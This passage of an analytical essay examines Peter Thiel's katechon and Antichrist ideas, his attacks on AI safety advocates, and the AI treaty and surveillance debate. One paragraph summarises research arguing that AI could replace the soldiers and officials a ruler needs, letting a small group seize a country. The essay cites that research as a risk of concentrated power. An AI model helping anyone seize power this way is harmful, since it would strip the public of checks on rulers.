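The katechon and the Antichrist can also merge more quickly. Thiel asked Cowen whether the Antichrist doesn't "just come to power by acting as a katechon", and gave the example of Thunberg, who wants to hold back climate change. The role fits because an Antichrist who promises safety from Armageddon is offering to restrain something.

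T-shirts at Thiel's Oxford lectures carried the slogan "Don't immanentize the katechon". It adapts a warning by the political philosopher Eric Voegelin against trying to build heaven (the eschaton, or final state of things) on earth. Thiel means that nobody should identify any actual government or movement as the katechon, because people who do will stop noticing when it goes bad.

He follows this advice only loosely. He has named Claudius and anti-communism, though he told Ferraresi that anti-communism was a "placeholder answer". In Rome, according to Spadaro, he connected the katechon with the emperor Constantine, the old Latin Mass and stable wealth, among other things.

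Thiel also sometimes concludes more from Girard's theory than it supports. During the Cold War the Americans and the Soviets copied each other's missiles, spy agencies and space programmes, but not each other's constitutions, and American voters kept voting presidents out of office. Rivalry can make two powers alike in some respects and leave them very different in others. Thiel is right to call it a "risk" that the katechon becomes the Antichrist, but he has no way to tell which katechons will do so.

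### The United States

Thiel's natural candidate for both katechon and Antichrist is America. Reason quotes him calling it "ground zero of the one-world state" and of the resistance to it. This is a reasonable description, since no world government could form if Washington refused to join, and no other country is better placed to lead one.

It is much less useful for deciding whether to support a particular policy. Suppose the United States cuts a large Chinese company off from dollar payments. Both of Thiel's labels fit this act, because it weakens a rival that might one day want to dominate the world and also tightens American control over the world's money. Farrow suspects that Thiel wants America to restrain China even at the risk of becoming more like China, and asks whether Western countries are already doing so with the help of their richest entrepreneurs.

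Thiel did tell Ferraresi that the American intelligence agencies, which had arguably played the katechon's part, had changed sides. He said secrecy let them do "morally dubious" things to stop communism and Islamic terrorism, but also hid "their decay into their opposite". Secrecy could plausibly have this effect, since outsiders can't correct an agency whose work is hidden from them. But his evidence is poor. He cited disclosures about USAID, the American foreign aid agency. Ferraresi's examples of these include drag shows for Venezuelan migrants in Ecuador, which may be a waste of government money but don't show an attempt to take over the world.

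On whether Trump is a katechon, a future Antichrist or neither, Ferraresi reports that Thiel "wouldn't say".

### Palantir

Douthat told Thiel in their interview that an Antichrist who wanted to impose order would probably use the tools Thiel was building. Such a ruler, he said, might end technological progress and still say, "I really like what Palantir has done so far". He asked whether Thiel, despite his public worries, might accidentally hasten the Antichrist's arrival.

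"I obviously don't think that that's what I'm doing", Thiel replied. According to the longer excerpt in The Nerd Reich, Douthat said he didn't think so either, then asked how the world would come to accept permanent authoritarian rule. But Thiel had answered a question about an accident by talking about his intentions. His own theory implies that intentions offer little protection, because the anti-communists did not intend to govern the world either.

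He conceded more in San Francisco. In a passage that appears only in The Nerd Reich's transcripts, he said that people start companies "like PayPal or Palantir" as alternatives and "get partially co-opted". He added that such companies are "never going to be simply in sync with DC". This does give him a limited defence, since a private company can refuse a contract or take the government to court, and a state that depends on such companies is weaker than one that owns everything.

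Palantir, however, makes much of its money by working for the state. e-flux's *The Algorithm and the Antichrist* lists contracts with the American immigration agency ICE, the Israeli army and Britain's National Health Service. Palantir's software combines records from separate databases, which is what a government would need to watch everybody. Thiel says the American intelligence agencies that buy it have decayed into the opposite of a katechon. If he believes this, he ought to explain why it is safe to sell to them. He could answer that China would be worse, but he says the same reasoning led the anti-communists astray.

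Palantir's case shows that Thiel cannot tell who is preparing a world state and who is resisting one by asking whether they are for or against technology. It does not make Palantir the Antichrist's company, since the same software can also help a hospital manage its waiting lists.

### The theologians' replies

Palaver, who published his criticism in February 2025, before the San Francisco series, wants Christians to "desacralize" the katechon. He relies on another part of Girard's theory, which holds that when rivalry threatens to tear a community apart, its members unite against a scapegoat. Killing the victim brings peace, and they come to regard both the victim and the killing as sacred. Ancient religion therefore used violence to limit violence. Palaver thinks the katechon does the same and "contains" violence in both senses of the word, since it limits violence and has violence inside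 it.

On this view, a government that keeps order may be necessary, but it is not holy. Palaver's model is Dietrich Bonhoeffer, the German pastor whom the Nazis executed in 1945. Bonhoeffer wrote that the restrainer is "not God" and "not without guilt", though God uses it to keep the world from falling apart. The Church's separate task is to live by a different standard and to call rulers to account.

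Palaver grants that Thiel sees how easily a katechon becomes an Antichrist, and that Thiel said in Paris in 2023 that the katechon was not enough. His more exact complaint is about the T-shirt slogan. Voegelin warned against bringing heaven into politics, but the katechon was never in heaven, and talking as if it were gives an ordinary human power a holiness it does not have. In practice, Palaver and Thiel agree that Christians should not worship any state, but they disagree about what to hope for. Palaver wants nations to give up some of their sovereignty and live together without a central world state. Thiel would probably see that as the first step towards a world state.

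Bartlett goes further in *On Not Counting on the Katechon, Part II*. He dates the letter to 40 or 41 AD, when the emperor Caligula ordered a statue of himself for the Temple in Jerusalem and sent 30,000 troops to install it. Petronius, the commanding general, seems to have stalled until Caligula's own guards killed the emperor. Bartlett identifies Caligula as the man who takes his seat in God's temple and the Roman administration as the restrainer, which Paul could not name in a public letter without seeming to support a coup. Paul never mentioned the katechon again after the crisis passed, and Bartlett concludes that the term has gained no theological value since.

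This explains a lot, including why the Thessalonians would have known what Paul meant, but it dates the letter unusually early. Most scholars who accept the letter as Paul's place it around 50, and Palaver thinks Paul did not write it. Bartlett's conclusion doesn't depend on his full theory, though. Paul told his readers that they knew what was restraining the man of lawlessness "now", so he must have meant something in the first century, and applying the word to the CIA is a metaphor.

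Farrow argues that Thiel and Wolfe, in their First Things essays, cast the technology entrepreneur as the katechon, the person who keeps inventions coming too fast for any world government to capture. The essays do not say this outright, and Farrow admits that he has "innovated a little" in putting it this way. Thiel's lectures give him some support, since Thiel told his audience that large private fortunes could help people resist the Antichrist. Farrow objects that what needs restraining is the lust for power, which entrepreneurs share with everyone else. Thiel's remark that the state partly captured two of his own companies, PayPal and Palantir, is an even more direct problem for the idea of the entrepreneur as restrainer.

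### Whether the idea gives any guidance

Cowen suggested that Thiel uses the katechon to explain why things have not collapsed, much as Cowen himself uses "muddling through." A more ordinary explanation for the absence of a world state is that no country is strong enough to conquer all the others, and few governments want to give up their power. Cowen said he could hardly imagine China taking over India. Thiel answered that after the attacks of September 2001 he too would have expected chaos, but that the Patriot Act and the tracking of money came instead. Those measures are examples of states watching people more closely, which they can do without merging.

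Someone who accepts the ordinary explanation can still learn from Thiel's warning. It is sensible to distrust any power that claims to be the only thing protecting humanity from disaster, especially when it asks for secrecy. This applies to a defence contractor as much as to a climate treaty. The usual liberal case for courts, elections and a free press is very similar, and it does not require anyone to identify the katechon.

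The Cold War example suggests a more specific test, although Thiel does not state it as a rule. A power that exists to stop a particular enemy should give up its special authority when the enemy is gone. Congress tried to write such a limit into law in 2001, when it set many of the Patriot Act's surveillance powers to expire at the end of 2005, but it made most of them permanent in 2006. The test is harder to apply to a threat such as terrorism, which doesn't end with a surrender, and Thiel has not said how anyone would know when the danger from China or from a one-world state had passed. He told Cowen that the katechon was "a somewhat useful concept" and that he would not put too much weight on it.

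## AI safety advocates as "legionnaires of the Antichrist"

Thiel is vague about who is holding the Antichrist back, but in San Francisco he named Thunberg and two writers on the dangers of AI, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom, as people he thinks are helping the Antichrist. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley and has argued for about twenty years that an AI much smarter than people could kill everyone. Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher, ran Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute until it closed in 2024, and his book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the same fear to many readers.

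### Being the Antichrist, resembling him and helping him

In the opening lecture, Thiel said of the modern, Luddite Antichrist, "It's someone like Greta or Eliezer" (Newser, *Peter Thiel Has Thoughts on the Antichrist*, 2025). In the second lecture, a week later, he added Bostrom and called all three legionnaires of the Antichrist. Reason quotes him as saying that such people "argue for world government to stop science", but the magazine added the word "who", which connects this charge to the people named.

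Thiel could mean that one of these people is the Antichrist, that the Antichrist will be a person of their kind, or that their campaigns will make the Antichrist's rise easier. His phrase "someone like Greta" fits the second reading, and "legionnaires" fits the third. The published excerpts contain no claim that Yudkowsky or anyone else is the Antichrist, and Thiel spent more effort ruling people out. He thought Joe Biden and Xi Jinping lacked the charisma, and he called Bill Gates "a very, very awful person" who was not "remotely able" to fill the role, according to Newser.

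Lichtenberg thinks Thiel regards the activists as naive people who are building institutions that a tyrant could later take over, although the word "legionnaire" normally implies knowing service. Fortune (2026) likewise describes Thiel's target as climate activism and AI scepticism that come with calls for far-reaching regulation and stronger global institutions. This version of the charge is the most defensible and the only one that evidence could settle.

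Thiel once funded some of this work himself. He began funding Yudkowsky's organisation, then called the Singularity Institute, in 2005, according to *The Optimist*, a book about Sam Altman and OpenAI quoted by Gizmodo. A year later, Thiel, Yudkowsky and the inventor Ray Kurzweil started the Singularity Summit, a conference at Stanford on the future of intelligent machines. At the time, the institute hoped to build a safe superintelligence itself, and Yudkowsky did not demand a worldwide halt until much later. Thiel's change of mind is therefore less strange than it looks, but he is almost certainly familiar with the arguments he now dismisses.

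### Effective altruism

The quotations from Thiel's San Francisco lectures in Reason, The Nerd Reich, Gizmodo and Newser do not mention effective altruism. His best-known remark about it came a year earlier, in an October 2024 interview for the Hoover Institution. He told Robinson that the Antichrist probably presents himself as a great humanitarian and philanthropist, "as an effective altruist, all of those kinds of things".

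Thiel thinks the Antichrist disguises himself by imitating Christ and tries to outdo him, as Marxists tried to create by force the world that the Sermon on the Mount promised to the poor. He told Robinson that it is good to act like the Good Samaritan, but that forcing everyone to do so produces something close to the opposite. In his view, charity becomes dangerous when it is combined with state power. By that standard, an effective altruist who lobbies for AI laws is at least open to suspicion, while one who gives a tenth of her salary to buy mosquito nets is harmless.

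In another 2024 interview, for Conversations with Tyler, Thiel compared effective altruists and San Francisco Bay Area rationalists to Calvinists. He said they present themselves as reasonable but privately believe that their minds are "spaghetti code" and that they can only become "a little bit less wrong". (LessWrong is a website Yudkowsky started.) He was criticizing their view of human reason and did not connect this criticism with the Antichrist.

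Thiel was harsher in Nashville in 2026. He spoke for about six hours over four Monday evenings at the Grand Lodge of Tennessee without identifying an Antichrist, according to Motycka in *Thiel's 'Antichrist' Never Turns Up*. Politico obtained recordings of the first two evenings. According to Tuddenham's account of them, Thiel said that effective altruism "has brainwashed a significant portion of the people working on AI" and that Barack Obama and Pope Leo XIV were using AI's unpopularity to make themselves more popular. "Obama knows the Democrats have no ideas, but they can at least oppose AI", he said.

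Obama had asked his party for a clear plan on AI and a framework for public debate, which is not the same as opposing AI. Thiel's accusation also differs from the one he made in San Francisco, which was about brainwashing. Brainwashed people believe what they say, but he describes Obama as merely finding the fear useful. The two accusations could both be true, since in Thiel's theory a cynical leader rises by exploiting sincere fears. But politicians often take up popular causes, and winning a congressional election doesn't give anyone power over the world.

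### A shared slogan

A member of the effective altruism movement has tried to put Thiel's case against it into logical order. The reconstruction rests on his interviews and seems to predate the San Francisco lectures, so it is a guide to his thinking and not a record of what he said there. In its religious form it runs roughly as follows:

1. The Antichrist will promise peace and safety and deliver a stagnant world state.
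2. AI is the only promising way out of stagnation.
3. The Antichrist will therefore try to slow and regulate AI, in the name of peace and safety.
4. Effective altruists want to slow and regulate AI, in the name of peace and safety.
5. Effective altruists are therefore the Antichrist.

The conclusion does not follow, even if every premise is true. A burglar may get into a house by saying he has come to read the gas meter, but most people who say this are telling the truth. Fire brigades, airlines and peace negotiators also promise peace or safety, so the promise is very weak evidence of who is making it. Two of the premises are also doubtful, since a tyrant might prefer to own the best AI and effective altruists disagree about whether to slow AI development.

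The same reconstruction has a secular form, which is better:

1. Totalitarian governments often win power by saying they need it to protect people from a threat.
2. An early sign of such a government is a demand for costly sacrifices against a threat that is not really very large.
3. AI safety fits this pattern, because AI will not change the world that much, while regulating it would cut off the only growth in sight and leave people fighting over fixed shares.
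4. Society should therefore accept more risk from new technology in return for growth.

This version of the argument depends almost entirely on whether the threat from AI is small, and no longer on anyone being the Antichrist or on a shared slogan. If Yudkowsky is right about the danger, an honest person would be expected to demand sacrifice as he does, and the early sign is a false alarm. Thiel grants that people should take apocalyptic fears about AI seriously, but he has said much less about whether anyone could control a machine far smarter than its makers, which is what the safety advocates mostly write about.

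### The treaty and the panopticon

Thiel's claim that AI safety advocates are unknowingly helping to build a world state needs evidence that the rules they want would lead to one. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares call for a treaty among the major powers to stop the race to superintelligence. Owners of the most advanced AI chips would have to keep them where international inspectors could monitor them, and the book suggests a limit of about eight such chips for anyone outside this system. Publishing research on more powerful AI methods would become illegal. Governments would have to be willing to destroy a data centre that broke the rules, even in a country that had not signed the treaty.

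The agreement would fall short of a world government, because its signatories would keep their own taxes, courts, armies and elections, and a citizen unhappy with one country could still move to another. But it would go well beyond an ordinary treaty, because it would bind countries that never agreed to it.

The inspections would also tend to spread. Training a leading model today takes an enormous building full of chips, which is hard to hide. As programmers learn to do the same with fewer chips, inspectors would have to search smaller and smaller places. Yudkowsky and Soares foresee this, which is why their limit is so low and why they want to ban the research itself. Thiel's picture of a state that monitors every keystroke exaggerates their proposal, but he is right that enforcing it would push toward more surveillance.

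The European Coal and Steel Community is a fairly good example for Thiel of a limited international body gaining broader powers. Six countries founded it in 1951 to manage two industries, and over the following decades it grew into a union with a parliament, a court and a currency. However, its members agreed to each step, and Britain was able to leave. The International Atomic Energy Agency is a bad example for him, because it has sent inspectors into nuclear plants around the world for more than sixty years without becoming a government. An AI treaty would probably create something more like the nuclear agency, though with a much more intrusive job.

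The claim that these people want to stop all science is wrong. Yudkowsky and Soares want to halt one line of research, and they recommend work on making humans more intelligent. Thunberg told the US Congress in 2019 to listen to the scientists, and in 2022 she said it would be a mistake for Germany to close working nuclear plants and burn coal instead.

Bostrom's paper "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019) contains more that Thiel can use. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white or grey, meaning useful or mixed, but there may be a black one, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it. He asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear bomb at home out of glass, metal and a battery. He argues that a society could protect itself from such a weapon only with extremely effective policing, and that some dangers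 would also require effective global governance. He describes a "high-tech panopticon" in which everyone wears a "freedom tag", his deliberately Orwellian name for a device with cameras and microphones.

Thiel told Robinson that Bostrom's answer to dangerous technology is "effective world government with extremely effective policing", and that it would force people not to hold too wide a range of views. This account is recognisable from the paper, but it leaves out that Bostrom's argument is conditional. Bostrom doesn't claim that the urn contains a black ball, and he says the case for such powers is only as strong as the probability that it does. He also warns that a despot could use the same powers to stay in power permanently, and he doubts that changing people's motives is a practical solution.

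On science, Bostrom's view is nearly the opposite of the one Thiel attributes to him. He writes in the paper that a general halt to technology is unrealistic and would be so harmful that it would itself be an existential catastrophe. Elsewhere he agrees with Thiel that permanent stagnation is a danger, listing it among the main kinds of existential risk.

### How much AI matters

Thiel's secular case depends on AI being a fairly minor danger but a very important source of growth. In the Douthat interview, he compared AI to the 1990s internet, describing AI as "more than a nothing burger" but less than a total transformation of society. He reasoned that a shortage of intelligence is not what holds progress back. He said the world already has many clever people it doesn't know how to use, and that an AI that is only "conventionally smart" may turn out to be conformist.

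Later results count against this estimate. The Riemann hypothesis, open since 1859, was proved with AI in November 2026. *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (GeekRadar, December 2026) reported that an internal OpenAI model had disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major open problem about the possible shapes of four-dimensional space. On both problems, AI supplied what clever people had failed to find in decades of work, and it is hard to call the results conformist.

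METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI, examined Anthropic's internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026). It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. The internet of 1998 did not obviously speed up its own improvement to this extent.

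Thiel could still reply that building houses and running drug trials take more than proofs, so permits, laboratories and factories may hold back growth however good the mathematics becomes. His comparison of AI with the internet would then hold for a while, but AI would also be a poor way out of stagnation.

If AI can do a large part of the world's science, Yudkowsky's treaty would prevent the discovery of far more medicines and cures than seemed likely in 2025. But the same abilities would make an uncontrolled system more dangerous, so a higher estimate of what AI can do does not settle the argument for either side. If Thiel cites the larger benefits, he also has to account for the larger risk.

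### Tyranny that lasts

The economist Bryan Caplan made the best secular version of Thiel's argument in his 2008 essay "The Totalitarian Threat". He observed that totalitarian governments in the 20th century weakened mainly because their leaders died and less committed men replaced them, and because their subjects could see that people abroad lived better. Under a totalitarian world government, there would be no other countries to compare with, and new technology might solve the problem of succession. Caplan estimated a 5 per cent chance that such a government would appear within a thousand years and then last for a thousand more. His essay appeared in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, which Bostrom co-edited, so at least one of the people Thiel calls legionnaires was helping to publish warnings about a permanent world tyranny long before the lectures.

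Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, has made a related criticism from within the AI safety movement. Her 2025 essay "In search of a dynamist vision for safe superhuman AI" borrows the writer Virginia Postrel's distinction between "dynamists", who trust experiment, competition and the correction of mistakes, and "stasists", who want someone to control society's direction. Toner worries that many of the movement's favourite proposals, such as keeping advanced AI in very few hands, are stasist. She takes the dangers of AI seriously and wants to handle them in ways that leave room for trial and error. Her criticism is more useful than Thiel's because she distinguishes safety measures that concentrate power from those that don't. For example, requiring companies to publish their safety tests gives no one control over the technology.

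Regulators are not the only possible source of dangerously concentrated power. Today even a dictator needs soldiers and officials to carry out his orders, and their refusal can limit what he does. Tom Davidson and colleagues at the research organisation Forethought argued in "AI-Enabled Coups" (2025) that AI could replace these people and so remove that limit. A small group with exclusive access to the best systems could then seize a country with little help. Leaving AI companies unregulated would not prevent this, and might make it easier.

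Thiel has acknowledged that AI can concentrate power. In a debate at Stanford in 2018 he said that "crypto is libertarian, AI is communist", because AI helps whoever holds the most data at the centre. He has also told Robinson that China could use face recognition to track people everywhere. When an audience member asked what might stop AI development, he objected that treating AI as the only technology that matters already hands the future to a small number of players. If AI does concentrate power, someone who fears a world tyranny should worry about the race to build it as well as the treaties to restrain it. Thiel's answer seems to be that AI will not be powerful enough to pose this threat, so his case again rests on the estimate he gave Douthat.

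### Yudkowsky's reply and Thiel's interests

Yudkowsky told The Washington Post he understood that authorities from several Christian denominations did not deem Thiel's view of AI regulation "compatible with conventional Christian belief". Newser reprints the statement, which names none of these authorities. Yudkowsky is not a Christian, and his dry reply declines the theological argument without addressing the political one. Thiel's claim that an AI treaty would concentrate power could be right even if his theology is poor.

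Other critics questioned his motives. Lichtenberg finds it too convenient that Thiel's Antichrist resembles everyone who wants to regulate Thiel, whose company Palantir and AI investments benefit from loose rules. Gizmodo calls the theory self-serving for much the same reason. Thiel's financial interest is a good reason to check his evidence carefully, especially where he misdescribes what his opponents want, but it doesn't show that he is wrong. He could profit from a belief that is sincere and even correct, and Lichtenberg allows that the theology may be sincere.

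His argument about its effect is stronger. Once AI regulators are called legionnaires of the Antichrist, he argues, nobody can discuss in good faith whether a particular rule is well designed. This is a fair criticism of Thiel's language, since Thiel chose a military word and spoke of brainwashing in Nashville. It would be unfair to the mildest version of his claim, that the regulators are only mistaken, because one can reason with mistaken people.

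People's financial interests don't predict their opinions about AI very well. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published an essay asking AI companies to slow the growth of their models' abilities so that safety work could catch up. Tuddenham notes that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk publicly backed him. All three men stand to lose a great deal from a real slowdown, though a cynic could say that the leading companies would welcome one because it would preserve their lead. None of the three wants to stop all science.

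The call for companies to slow down by agreement among themselves is awkward for Thiel, because such an agreement does not need a world state. His best answer would be that it could not last. A company that kept to it would soon worry about rivals in China, and would then have a strong reason to ask governments for a treaty that covered those rivals too.
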